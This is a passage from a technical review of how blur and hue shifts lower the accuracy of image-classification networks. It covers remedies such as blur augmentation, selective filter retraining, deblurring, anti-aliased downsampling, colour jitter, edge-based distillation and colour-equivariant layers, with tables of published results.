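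When blur is heavier, less of the lost accuracy is recovered. Pei and colleagues blurred Caltech-256 images with streaks of 15 to 40 pixels and trained VGG-16 on clear images, on images with the same blur as the test images, or on all levels together. They also ran a deblurring program on the test images and classified the results with the model trained on clear images.

| Length of streak | Clear training | Clear training, deblurred test | Same blur | All levels mixed |
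|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| 15 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| 25 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| 40 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 59.0 | 61.3 |

Mixed training raised accuracy at the longest streak more than fivefold but lowered accuracy on clear images by 4.8 points. Even a network trained on the same blur it was tested on was 22 points less accurate on blurred images than on clear ones, probably in part because the blur destroyed information needed to classify them. Each streak length was paired with a single angle (15 pixels at 15 degrees, for example), so the experiment does not show whether the gains extend to other angles.

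Recent experiments also show that blurring a small share of the training images is enough to restore much of the accuracy lost to blur. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained without blur scored about 20 per cent on images blurred with σ = 2. Accuracy rose above 80 per cent when 10 to 20 per cent of the training images had that blur. Larger shares of strongly blurred images lowered accuracy on clean images, while training with a light blur of σ = 0.5 left it at about 92 per cent.

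Training on blurred images also helps a large model that processes both images and text. *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) fine-tuned InternVL2.5-26B to read the displays of measuring devices. The model's score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct text, was 32.92 without fine-tuning, 88.89 after fine-tuning on 10,000 images without motion blur, and 95.16 when about a fifth of the training images had motion blur. Learning the task therefore raised the score far more than learning to cope with blur.

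In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017), models trained on blurred images did well on blur but failed on other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) as evidence that people handle blur better than networks do, even after the networks are fine-tuned on blurred images.

### Retraining only the most affected filters

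Fine-tuning every weight needs many labelled images, and a user with a blurry camera may have few. Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues therefore retrained only a quarter of the filters in selected layers and froze the rest (*Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, 2019).

To choose the filters, they passed a clean and a distorted copy of each image through the network and measured how much each feature map changed. They used the earth mover's distance, which treats the two maps as piles of soil and computes the least work needed to turn one into the other. For each image, the filter whose map changed most received ten points, the next received nine, and so on down to one. They retrained the filters with the most points overall.

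On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with moderate blur, retraining only the most affected quarter of the filters gave higher accuracy than retraining all filters in the same layers when few distorted training images were available, but lower accuracy when there were many. It always gave higher accuracy than retraining the least affected quarter, which confirms that the ranking is useful. Under strong blur on CIFAR-100, retraining all the filters worked better at every sample size. Under the weakest blur, accuracy could improve by about 2 points at best, and retraining the most affected quarter could reduce it.

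The "strong" blur had σ = 2.25 on images 32 pixels wide, equivalent to a σ of nearly 16 on images 224 pixels wide. Bianchi and colleagues expect the method to work better on larger images but did not test it on ImageNet. Their accuracy curves cover only distorted images, so it is unknown how much the method lowers accuracy on undistorted ones.

Blur and noise mostly affected the same filters. In the first layer of the CIFAR-100 network, which has 96 filters, 19 of the 24 most sensitive to blur were also among the 24 most sensitive to noise. An overlap of about six would be expected by chance. Retraining these filters on one distortion might therefore help with the other, but Bianchi and colleagues leave this idea for later work.

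### Deblurring before classification

Another approach is to repair the image instead of changing the network. In principle, someone who knows the kernel can undo a Gaussian blur by dividing each wave's amplitude by H(f). With σ = 2, this multiplies detail at 0.25 cycles per pixel by 139, along with any camera noise at that frequency. The blur also shrinks a pattern at that frequency from an amplitude of 50 grey levels to 0.36, which is less than the rounding error of up to half a level introduced when the image is saved. Deblurring programs therefore have to estimate the weakest detail from what photographs generally look like.

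Vasiljevic and colleagues tested deblurring with the true kernel on a subset of ImageNet with ten images per class. It raised the original VGG-16's top-5 accuracy under the radius-8 disk blur from 61.57 to 87.00 per cent. Fine-tuning the network on the four disk blurs gave 87.15 per cent on the same images without using the kernel. Deblurring took about four minutes per image on a graphics processor, whereas a fine-tuned network takes no longer to run than the original.

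Pei and colleagues gained much less from deblurring. It raised accuracy by 5.2 points for 15-pixel streaks and by less than a point for 40-pixel streaks (see the table of streak lengths). Their program had to estimate the blur kernel from the blurred picture itself, and their streaks were long, so errors in the estimate may explain much of the difference.

Their explanation, that deblurring adds no new information for the classifier, is true when the program has only the blurred picture to work from, but it can't be the whole reason. A network trained on sharp images fails on blurred ones partly because they differ from its training images, so a program that makes them look sharp again can help without adding information. Vasiljevic and colleagues' 25-point gain shows how large this benefit can be when the restoration is accurate.

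### Why a better-looking picture may not help

Restoration programs are usually designed to produce pictures that people find clear, but a classifier depends on its filters responding as they did in training. To compare the two standards, Paul and colleagues scored distorted images with BRISQUE and NIMA, two programs that predict how people would rate an image's quality, and correlated the scores with a classifier's confidence in the correct class. For motion blur, the correlation was only 0.1 with BRISQUE and similarly weak with NIMA. For compression, the correlation with NIMA was 0.5.

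Restoring an image can make it look better to people while lowering a classifier's accuracy. The program may smooth away faint texture that a viewer wouldn't miss, as Hendrycks and Dietterich's denoising filter did when it raised ResNet-50's errors, or it may sharpen an edge into a shape that wasn't in the network's training data. *Restore What Matters* (2026) reports mixed results in recognising people through turbulent air. Restoration raised the rate of correct one-to-one matches from 62.6 to 63.5 per cent, but when the system searched a larger collection, the share of people who appeared among its top 20 candidates fell from 87.2 to 86.5 per cent. Training the restoration and recognition steps together and choosing better video frames brought the two figures to 64.1 and 87.4 per cent, both slightly higher than without restoration.

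Restoration also helps little if the classifier is already accurate on the raw image. *Computational imaging through turbid, bubbly and flowing water near the telescope* (2026) found an accuracy of 96.76 per cent on single raw frames taken through disturbed water and 97.22 per cent on images restored from a burst of frames, a difference well within the margin of error. The exception was clear water with bubbles and a running motor, where restoration raised accuracy from 80.7 to 91.3 per cent. That result comes from 50 images in five categories, and the interval for the gain, corrected for testing seven conditions, is 0.7 to 22 percentage points.

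Paul and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from the weak correlation. If a quality score is going to decide which video frames to discard, it should predict the classifier's difficulty instead of a viewer's. They trained a small network to estimate

score = average over classifiers of [(C + R)_original − (C + R)_distorted]

where C is the confidence in the correct class and R is (N − rank)/N for N classes, so that R is close to one when the correct class ranks near the top. A high score means that the distortion has done a lot of damage. Discarding the worst frames reduced false positives in a face recognition system by 17 per cent, about three times the reduction with BRISQUE, and the check took 14 milliseconds per frame. The remedy suits a video camera, which will soon supply another frame, better than a single photograph that nobody can retake.

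### Anti-aliased downsampling

The last remedy adds blur inside the network. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only some of the values, which can turn fine detail into false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of the row 5 0 5 0 5 0 gives 5 5 5, but if the row moves by one pixel, the result is 0 0 0. Averaging neighboring values first, with the weights (¼, ½, ¼), turns every value away from the edges into 2.5 in both rows, so the shift no longer changes the result.

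*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021) describes a ResNet-101 that applies a small Gaussian blur before every such step. The network learns the width of each blur, but deeper layers must blur more because the researchers had found more fine detail in their feature maps. They also replaced the ReLU with a function that levels off for large inputs. The table gives error rates on ImageNet and ImageNet-C, with the corruption errors averaged over the five severities.

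| Images | Ordinary ResNet-101 | Anti-aliased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.6 | 18.6 | −4.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 68.9 | 61.5 | −7.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 65.0 | 59.9 | −5.1 |
| Defocus blur | 61.5 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 74.7 | 66.3 | −8.4 |
| Motion blur | 60.2 | 60.0 | −0.2 |
| Zoom blur | 61.8 | 60.0 | −1.8 |

Anti-aliasing reduced errors less on images with defocus, motion or zoom blur than on clean images. The anti-aliased network is more accurate overall, but these three blurs lower its accuracy more than they lower the ordinary network's. This makes sense because anti-aliasing removes fine detail before it can cause errors, and a blurred photograph has little fine detail left to remove. Noise consists largely of fine detail, which fits the much larger gain on noisy images. Frosted-glass blur may benefit for the same reason if its shuffled pixels act like noise.

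The method does help with small movements of the image. On ImageNet-P's rotation sequences, the share of steps at which the prediction changed fell from 6.39 to 4.12 per cent. The method did not lower accuracy on clean images, but each pass through the training set took 22.6 minutes instead of 16.3, though the network needed slightly fewer passes. Hossain and colleagues trained their networks from the start with the new layers, so someone who already has a pre-trained ResNet would have to retrain it to get these results.

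## How hue shifts lower accuracy and what restores it

A hue shift changes the colours in a picture, for example from red to green or from yellow to blue, and leaves every pixel in its place. Image files store a colour as red, green and blue values (R, G, B), which run from 0 to 1 here. The HSV colour space describes the same colour by its hue, saturation and value. The value V is the largest of the three numbers. If C is the difference between the largest and the smallest, the saturation is S = C/V, and the hue H is an angle:

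- H = 60° · (G − B)/C if red is largest
- H = 60° · (2 + (B − R)/C) if green is largest
- H = 60° · (4 + (R − G)/C) if blue is largest

If the calculated hue is negative, 360 degrees is added to it. Red lies at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. A grey pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so C is zero and the pixel has no hue. Shifting the hue of a photograph therefore leaves its black, white and grey areas unchanged.

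Software shifts hue in one of two ways. The first adds an angle to H, keeps S and V, and converts the result back to red, green and blue. The second treats (R, G, B) as a point in space and rotates it about the grey axis, the line from black (0, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1). For an angle θ, the new values are

R′ = mR + nG + qB

G′ = qR + mG + nB

B′ = nR + qG + mB

where m = (1 + 2 cos θ)/3, n = (1 − cos θ)/3 − sin θ/√3 and q = (1 − cos θ)/3 + sin θ/√3.

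A shift of 180 degrees turns yellow, (1, 1, 0), into a different blue depending on the method. Adding the angle moves H from 60 to 240 degrees, which is pure blue, (0, 0, 1). In the rotation, m is −1/3 and n and q are both 2/3, so yellow becomes (1/3, 1/3, 4/3). The software then clips the blue value to 1, the most a screen can show, which gives a paler blue, (1/3, 1/3, 1). At 120 degrees, m and n are 0 and q is 1, so the rotation passes each channel's value to the next channel, as adding the angle also does. The two methods agree for all colours only at multiples of 120 degrees, although Lengyel and colleagues treat them as the same shift.

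Both methods also change brightness. Greyscale conversion usually computes it as

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

with the largest weight on green, to which the eye is most sensitive. Yellow has a brightness of 0.886, pure blue 0.114 and the clipped blue about 0.41. If a yellow flower stands against a blue background, adding 180 degrees to H swaps the two colours, and a bright flower on a dark ground becomes a dark flower on a bright one. Even a classifier that used only brightness would receive a different picture.

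Changing brightness without changing hue can lower accuracy. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied all three colour channels by the same factor. Halving the brightness lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.75 to 79.99 per cent. Doubling it, which erases detail in the lightest areas through clipping, lowered accuracy to 71.64 per cent. These results are only a rough guide to the effect of a hue shift, because a uniform brightness change keeps light areas lighter than dark ones and a hue shift may not.

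### Measured losses on ImageNet

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained several versions of a ResNet-34 and tested them on the ImageNet validation images at ten hue angles, from 0 to 324 degrees in steps of 36. Their averages include the unshifted images, so the fourth column below gives the average for only the nine nonzero shifts.

| Training | Clean | All ten angles | Nine shifted angles | Greyscale |
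|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 61.8 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 49.5 |
| With added noise | 74.4 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| With stylised images | 72.2 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 65.1 |

The ordinary network loses 13.4 points of accuracy under a hue shift and 11.5 when the images are converted to greyscale. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from losing the correct colours, and wrong colours add only about two points. Those two points could also come from changes in brightness, since greyscale conversion preserves brightness and a hue shift does not.

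Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made hue robustness worse. The adversarially trained network lost 17 points of accuracy under a hue shift, more than the ordinarily trained network, and its accuracy on unaltered images was already lower. Its training changed each colour channel by at most 8 levels out of 255, while a hue shift can change a channel by the full range. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages the network from using fine texture and so may make it rely more on colour. This fits the 16.5 points the network lost when the images were converted to greyscale.

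Training a network to favour shape raised its accuracy over the ten hue angles by only half a point compared with the ordinary network. The shape-trained network, in the fourth row, learned from ordinary images and from copies in which a style-transfer program had replaced the textures. When tested on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, it chose the shape about twice as often as the ordinary network did. A network that prefers shape can evidently still use colour.

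Unlike a hue shift, a coloured overlay also tints grey areas, so it is more like coloured light. In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) covered 50,000 ImageNet pictures with each of 27 uniform colours at a transparency of 0.4. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.83 per cent to 82.65 under black, 81.94 under mid-grey and 79.44 under white, but to 51.72 under green and 49.27 under magenta. All the overlays reduce contrast, so the much larger losses under saturated colours must come mainly from the tint.

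There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. AlexNet scores 71.59 per cent on the clean images, compared with 56.5 per cent on the usual validation set, so the images were easier than usual, and the paper doesn't explain why. A second table in the same paper lists different results for ResNet-50, including 71.96 per cent under a black overlay. A 40 per cent black overlay multiplies the brightness by 0.6, and Hu and colleagues measured 82.79 per cent at that brightness. That agrees with the first table, which is probably more reliable.

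Networks differed widely under the overlays. GoogLeNet, another older ImageNet network, had a clean accuracy of 75.87 per cent and never fell below 63.95, while AlexNet fell to 11.60 per cent under green. Hu and Shi also cite a 2020 attack by Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty that altered the colour channels and reduced accuracy by an average of 41 per cent across three families of networks. Attacks are designed to find harmful changes, so this figure is weak evidence of how much an ordinary camera's colour errors would reduce accuracy.

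### How hue enters the first layers

A filter in the first layer has separate weights for red, green and blue. If the three weights are equal, the filter responds to the sum R + G + B, which does not change under rotation about the grey axis (apart from clipping). If the weights differ, the response depends on hue, as in the earlier red-minus-green example.

Kihara and colleagues shifted the hue of a picture in steps of 30 degrees and plotted how the channels in the first layers of the ordinary ResNet-34 responded. Many channels changed strongly, starting with the first convolution. Very few early channels changed in a network trained only on the predictions of an event-camera model, without ordinary labels. This network's first-layer filters also weighted the three colours more alike, with a correlation of 0.747 between colour channels, compared with 0.549 in the ordinary network.

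That network classified only 53.5 per cent of clean images correctly, so it is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a classifier. The more accurate network in the table, which learned from both labels and event predictions, has a first-layer correlation of 0.544, no higher than the ordinary network's. Its resistance to hue shifts must therefore arise at least partly in later layers.

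Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why the first layer has trouble separating edges from colours. Each unit there computes one weighted sum, so a unit that gives a positive result for an edge from red to green gives a negative one for the same edge from green to red. They trained a single unit to tell edges of random colours from random noise, and after 1,000 updates it was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A small network with three filters and a second layer reached 99.9 per cent.

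A deeper network could combine several colour-dependent edges into one general edge detector, but training on photographs only weakly encourages this. In a pre-trained VGG-16, the best unit in the second convolutional layer separated edges from noise with at most 63 per cent accuracy. From the third layer on, some units exceeded 90 per cent for most edge directions.

### Why flowers suffer more than cars

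Lengyel and colleagues measured the effect of hue shifts on eight datasets. They trained every network themselves, using a ResNet-44 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-18 for the rest, so the results are not for off-the-shelf weights. They trained the ordinary networks on cropped and mirrored images without colour changes. The table shows accuracy on the original test images and average accuracy over hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees.

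| Dataset | Clean | Hue-shifted | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 91 |
| STL-10 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 81 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 54.7 | 78 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5 | 55.6 | 73 |
| Caltech-101 | 71.6 | 51.1 | 71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 66 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 69.9 | 37.6 | 54 |
| Flowers-102 | 66.8 | 13.4 | 20 |

The loss of accuracy varies between datasets largely because colour identifies some classes better than others. CIFAR-10 has broad categories such as ship and frog, which differ in shape and setting as well as colour. The 102 flower species often have similar outlines, and petal colour helps a lot in telling them apart. Pet breeds lie in between, since fur comes in a limited range of natural colours and a hue shift can turn a ginger cat green.

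Colour can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small pictures, but CIFAR-100 has 100 narrower classes, so a small change in the features is more likely to push an image into a neighbouring class. Cars are a clearer exception. The network lost 21 points on them, even though a car's colour is almost no help in identifying its model. Lengyel and colleagues give the example of a network trained mostly on red cars that then struggles with the same car in blue. With few pictures of each model, the network can treat a colour that happens to be common in the training set as a sign of the model.

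Results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, fit this account. Its digits already appear in many colours, and the colour never indicates which digit is shown. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers performed well on images with an inverted colour spectrum, and that the best special training method in the comparison improved on them only marginally. It attributes this result to the variety of hues in the training data.

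### Training on shifted colours

Colour jitter creates that variety by randomly changing the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of each training image. Lengyel and colleagues compared it with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a training image, and with two changes to the network. The first, colour-equivariant layers, applies each filter in three hues. The second, CIConv-W, replaces the colour input with a quantity designed to stay the same when the lighting changes. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy on hue-shifted images.

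| Method | ImageNet | Flowers-102 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.7 / 54.7 | 66.8 / 13.4 | 76.5 / 55.6 |
| Colour jitter | 69.4 / 67.1 | 68.8 / 68.4 | 80.6 / 80.7 |
| Equivariant, first two stages | 70.0 / 62.3 | 68.4 / 33.3 | 77.1 / 68.2 |
| Equivariant, all stages | 66.9 / 56.9 | 68.2 / 33.3 | 76.2 / 67.2 |
| Two stages + jitter | 69.4 / 68.7 | 71.7 / 71.4 | 80.3 / 80.3 |
| All stages + jitter | 65.6 / 64.5 | 74.2 / 73.9 | 79.8 / 79.8 |
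| AugMix | not tested | 75.5 / 16.0 | 82.3 / 68.7 |
| All stages + AugMix | not tested | 78.1 / 41.4 | 80.8 / 73.6 |
| CIConv-W | 65.8 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 59.0 | 79.5 / 78.7 |
| CIConv-W + jitter | 66.0 / 65.0 | 75.1 / 75.7 | 81.6 / 81.4 |

On ImageNet, jitter alone recovers 12.4 of the 15 points of accuracy lost to hue shifts and lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points. Equivariant layers in the first two of the network's four stages recover half of the loss, and the two methods together recover 94 per cent. Jitter has an advantage in this comparison because it trains the network on the same kind of change that the test uses.

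On cars, jitter also raised clean accuracy by 4 points. This supports the idea that the ordinary network had been using paint colours that happened to go with certain car models. Jitter made those colours unreliable during training, so the network had to learn other features.

AugMix raised accuracy on unaltered flowers from 66.8 to 75.5 per cent but left it at 16.0 per cent on hue-shifted ones. None of its standard alterations is a hue shift, so the network could still rely on petal colour. On cars, AugMix raised hue-shifted accuracy by 13 points. Hu and Shi likewise found that a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix was more accurate than an ordinary one under coloured overlays, but the flower results show that robustness to one colour change doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

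Lengyel and colleagues also varied the strength of the hue jitter on Flowers-102. In PyTorch, a strength of 0.1 allows shifts of up to 36 degrees in either direction. For the ordinary ResNet-18, stronger jitter widened the range of hues at which the network worked well. The colour-equivariant network gained more from weak jitter, and settings above 0.2 brought no clear further benefit. Its filters cover shifts of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so every hue is within 60 degrees of one of them, which is less than the 72 degrees that a strength of 0.2 allows.

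All these networks were trained with jitter from the start, so the experiments do not show how much accuracy a pre-trained ResNet-50 would recover from brief fine-tuning with jitter.

### Learning from edges

Kihara and colleagues taught networks to depend less on colour by using a teacher network trained on recordings without colour. The recordings came from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures moving edges but not areas of constant brightness. Earlier researchers had made them by showing each ImageNet picture on a monitor and recording it with such a camera. The teacher, a ResNet-34, reached 48.43 per cent accuracy on these recordings.

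In distillation, a student network learns to match the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. For each photograph, the student ResNet-34 minimised

L = 0.8 · CE + 0.2 · T² · KL

CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the student gives the correct label a low probability. KL measures how much the student's probabilities for the photograph differ from the teacher's for the matching event recording. Dividing the class scores by T = 3 before the softmax spreads the probabilities out, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher gives relatively high probabilities.

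The student averaged 65.4 per cent over the ten hue angles, 3.6 points more than the ordinary network, but its clean accuracy was 4.2 points lower. In a mix of normal and hue-shifted test images, the student is more accurate overall only if nearly half or more are shifted. A stronger training recipe reduced the student's gain. With that recipe, the ordinary network scored 75.9 per cent on clean images and 64.0 on shifted ones, while the student scored 70.8 and 65.8.

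This benefit doesn't require an event camera. Kihara and colleagues trained another teacher on edge maps made from the ordinary photographs with a standard program, the Canny detector. Its student did slightly better than the event-camera student on both clean and hue-shifted images, and it is more accurate overall than the ordinary network once about 35 per cent of the images are shifted. The event-camera student had other advantages, such as greater resistance to fine-grained noise, but edge maps look like the better choice for hue shifts alone.

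Le and Kayal built edge detection into the network instead. They replaced its first layer with units that compute

o = Σ_c α_c · |w · (p_c − mean of p_c)| + b

where p_c is a patch of one colour channel, w is a pattern of weights that all three channels share, α_c is a positive weight for the channel and b is a constant. Subtracting the mean removes the absolute colour, and the absolute value makes the direction of the edge irrelevant.

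At an edge from yellow (1, 1, 0) to blue (0, 0, 1), for example, the weights (−1, +1) give −1, −1 and +1 in the three channels. An ordinary filter with equal colour weights adds these up to −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. After a 180-degree hue shift in HSV, the colours swap places and the same filter gives +1. The new unit adds the absolute values instead, which gives 3 in both cases. It isn't fully invariant to hue, however. An edge from black to red changes one channel and gives 1, but if a hue shift turns the red into yellow, two channels change and the unit gives 2.

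The table shows the accuracy of a small VGG network on CIFAR-10. In the colour-shifted images, the hue changes at random and the saturation changes slightly. In the negative images, every channel value is reversed.

| Network | Clean | Colour-shifted | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 61.4 | 32.7 |
| Edge units | 77.5 | 73.2 | 76.3 |
| Training on shifted colours | 82.3 | 80.5 | 51.3 |
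| Both | 81.1 | 80.4 | 81.1 |

Edge units cut the relative loss of accuracy on colour-shifted images from 25.8 to 5.6 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by more than 5 points. Training on shifted colours worked better on those images, because the network had already seen the same transformation, and it barely lowered clean accuracy. It didn't prepare the network for negatives, where edge units helped far more. Combining the two methods worked for both shifted colours and negatives. Edge units were less successful on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Le and Kayal report that they lowered clean accuracy from 52.4 to 44.1 per cent and raised accuracy on colour-shifted images only from 31.0 to 33.6 per cent.

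### Filters in three hues

The colour-equivariant layers of Lengyel and colleagues adapt the group convolution that Cohen and Welling developed for rotated images. Their layer rotates the filter's colours instead of its position. Write p for the three colour values of a pixel, w for the filter's three weights at that position, and H for a rotation of 120 degrees about the grey axis. The response to a hue-shifted pixel is the dot product (Hp) · w. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so turning both back by 120 degrees gives

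(Hp) · w = p · (H⁻¹w)

Shifting the image forward therefore has the same effect as shifting the filter backward. The layer makes three copies of each filter, w, Hw and H²w, and computes a response for each one:

r_k = Σ p · (Hᵏw), for k = 0, 1, 2

where the sum runs over the pixels under the filter. If the image shifts by m steps of 120 degrees, the new responses are

r′_k = Σ (Hᵐp) · (Hᵏw) = Σ p · (Hᵏ⁻ᵐw) = r_(k−m)

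with k − m counted around the cycle of three. The responses stay the same and change places.

The copies of the red-minus-green filter, (1, −1, 0), are (0, 1, −1), which computes green minus blue, and (−1, 0, 1), which computes blue minus red.

| Pixel | Red − green | Green − blue | Blue − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish (200, 50, 50) | 150 | 0 | −150 |
| Greenish (50, 200, 50) | −150 | 150 | 0 |

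When the pixel turns green, the response of 150 moves to the next copy instead of disappearing, and its position in the row still shows the colour. Later layers move their filter weights around the same cycle. Finally, the network takes the largest of the three responses, which makes its output invariant to hue shifts of 120 degrees. When Lengyel and colleagues removed this last step in one experiment, the network lost as much accuracy under hue shifts as an ordinary one.

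The design is robust only to the hue shifts built into it. On Flowers-102 without jitter, accuracy peaked at −120, 0 and 120 degrees and fell in between, which explains why the average over all shifts was only 33.3 per cent. Using more hue-shifted copies of each filter improved both robustness and clean accuracy on that dataset, but the copies need more parameters, so a network of fixed size must have fewer distinct filters.

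The extra parameters these layers need also explain why applying them in all four stages did worse on ImageNet than applying them in two. To keep the total number of parameters equal, Lengyel and colleagues narrowed the four-stage network from 64 channels to 55 and the two-stage network to 63. Computation still rose, from 3.59 billion multiply-and-add operations per image to 7.37 billion with two equivariant stages and 10.32 billion with four. The two-stage version takes the largest response after the second stage and uses ordinary layers after that.

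On the Flowers dataset, colour equivariance in the network's late stages helped, especially when combined with colour jitter. Lengyel and colleagues measured how strongly the units of an ordinary network respond to colour on several datasets, and found that late equivariance helped most on the datasets where the units were most colour-selective.

Preprocessing also has to change, because the usual channel normalisation subtracts a different mean from red, green and blue, after which a hue shift is no longer a rotation about the grey axis. The equivariant network therefore uses the same mean and standard deviation for all three channels, which did not affect accuracy. Like the rotation-equivariant networks, it can't reuse the weights of an ordinary pre-trained ResNet.

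### Exact shifts of hue and saturation

Rotating the filters is exact only when no colour needs clipping. Steps of 120 degrees never cause clipping, but most other steps do, as with the yellow pixel. In 2024, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette avoided clipping by shifting the image instead of the filters. Their network makes several copies of the image, adds a different angle to the hue of each, and processes them all with shared weights. It works in HSL, which resembles HSV but uses luminance in place of value. Hue angles wrap around the circle, so nothing falls outside the permitted range.

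In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023 and 2024 designs on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They trained the networks on scenes in warm colours and tested them on scenes in cold ones. An ordinary ResNet-44 misclassified 51.25 per cent of the test scenes. With three hue steps, the 2023 design misclassified 0.02 per cent and the 2024 design 0.03 per cent. With four steps, where rotating the filters is no longer exact, the 2023 design misclassified 0.60 per cent and the 2024 design none. The 2024 design's correction therefore adds little compared with the gain that both designs offer over an ordinary network.

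The 2024 network also covers saturation and luminance, which run from a minimum to a maximum and do not wrap around. It treats a change in saturation as a shift along a line and clips any value beyond the end. If a pixel has a saturation of 0.9, adding 0.5 gives 1.4, which the network clips to 1. Subtracting 0.5 then gives 0.5 instead of the original 0.9.

The 2026 design places saturation on a circle. It sets

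s = ½ + ½ sin θ

and shifts the angle θ instead of s. A saturation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Four steps of 90 degrees give saturations of 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.9 again, so every shift is reversible and needs no clipping. Each saturation between the two extremes belongs to two angles on the circle, which mathematicians call a double cover. Luminance gets similar treatment.

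This reduced the average saturation equivariance error, which measures how far the features depart from the predicted change, from 0.445 to about 0.000005. But equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts of θ. If a camera raises the saturation of every pixel by 0.1, θ changes by different amounts at different pixels, so the network is not exactly equivariant to that change.

For hue alone, the 2024 and 2026 designs perform identically. The 2026 design does better when saturation or luminance changes, but the gains vary. On pictures of toys, when the models were trained under medium light and tested under low light, the 2024 design had an error rate of 34.83 per cent and the 2026 design, with the same number of steps, 14.42 per cent. On pet photographs with much lower saturation, the best version had an error rate of 38.91 per cent, compared with 57.92 per cent for an ordinary ResNet. On cars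 with the same change, the version that handles only saturation did worse than the ordinary ResNet, with an error rate of 42.91 per cent compared with 37.34 per cent.

Tissue images from five hospitals suggest that real colour differences are not always hue shifts. Yang and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 28.91 per cent of images that differed in colour from the training set. Making the network equivariant to hue barely reduced the error rate, to 27.53 per cent, but making it equivariant to saturation reduced it to 12.11 per cent. Saturation varied unevenly across the dataset. It therefore helps to measure which property of the colours has changed before choosing a remedy.

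### What a classifier loses by ignoring colour

Colour invariance makes a network immune to hue shifts, but it discards any information that colour carries. Lengyel and colleagues built a test to make this loss as harmful as possible. Handwritten digits appeared in red, green or blue, and the network had to name both digit and colour, which makes 30 classes. A network with greyscale input reached 24.2 per cent accuracy, an ordinary network 71.6 per cent and a colour-equivariant one 91.4 per cent. Many of the classes had few training examples, and the equivariant network could use what it had learned from a red 7 to recognise a blue one.

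In a second test, each of the ten digits had a typical hue, and the researchers varied how far individual examples strayed from it. The equivariant network was more accurate than the ordinary one at every setting. An invariant version, which took the largest response across the hues, became more accurate than the equivariant network once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48 degrees. By then, colour was too weakly related to the digit to justify the capacity that the equivariant network used to represent it.

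Colour seems to add little to accuracy on ordinary photographs once a network is trained without it. Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with colour and greyscale input on six datasets without any colour shift. Greyscale raised the error rate by 1.1 points on Caltech-101 and by 0.6 on CIFAR-10, made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and slightly lowered the error rate on the cars and pets datasets. Most of these differences are within the variation between training runs.

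Even on flowers, the evidence that discarding colour lowers accuracy is mixed. CIConv-W with jitter, which removes much of the colour information in two ways, reached 75.1 per cent on unaltered flowers, compared with 66.8 for the ordinary network. The colour-equivariant network with AugMix, which keeps colour, had the best result on unaltered flowers, at 78.1 per cent. But it fell to 41.4 per cent under hue shifts, while CIConv-W with jitter stayed at 75.7. Invariance may have lowered accuracy on unaltered flowers by a few points, though the two networks differ in too many ways to be sure. On CIFAR-100, CIConv-W reached only 38.8 per cent, compared with 71.3 for the ordinary network. Jitter lowered accuracy there by just 2 points, so most of that loss must come from the CIConv-W layer rather than the missing colour.

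Kihara and colleagues' figures suggest that converting every picture to greyscale is rarely a good way to make an already trained classifier invariant to hue. Their ordinary ResNet-34 scored 62.4 per cent in greyscale, 2 points more than on hue-shifted images and 11.5 less than on normal ones, so conversion would help only if more than about 85 per cent of the pictures had shifted hues. The true threshold would be higher, because greyscale conversion can't undo the changes in brightness that a hue shift causes. A student network that learned from a greyscale teacher did much better. It scored 69.5 per cent in greyscale and, in colour, 74.6 per cent, which is slightly above the ordinary network's accuracy on normal images.

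## Why some pre-trained models lose less accuracy than others

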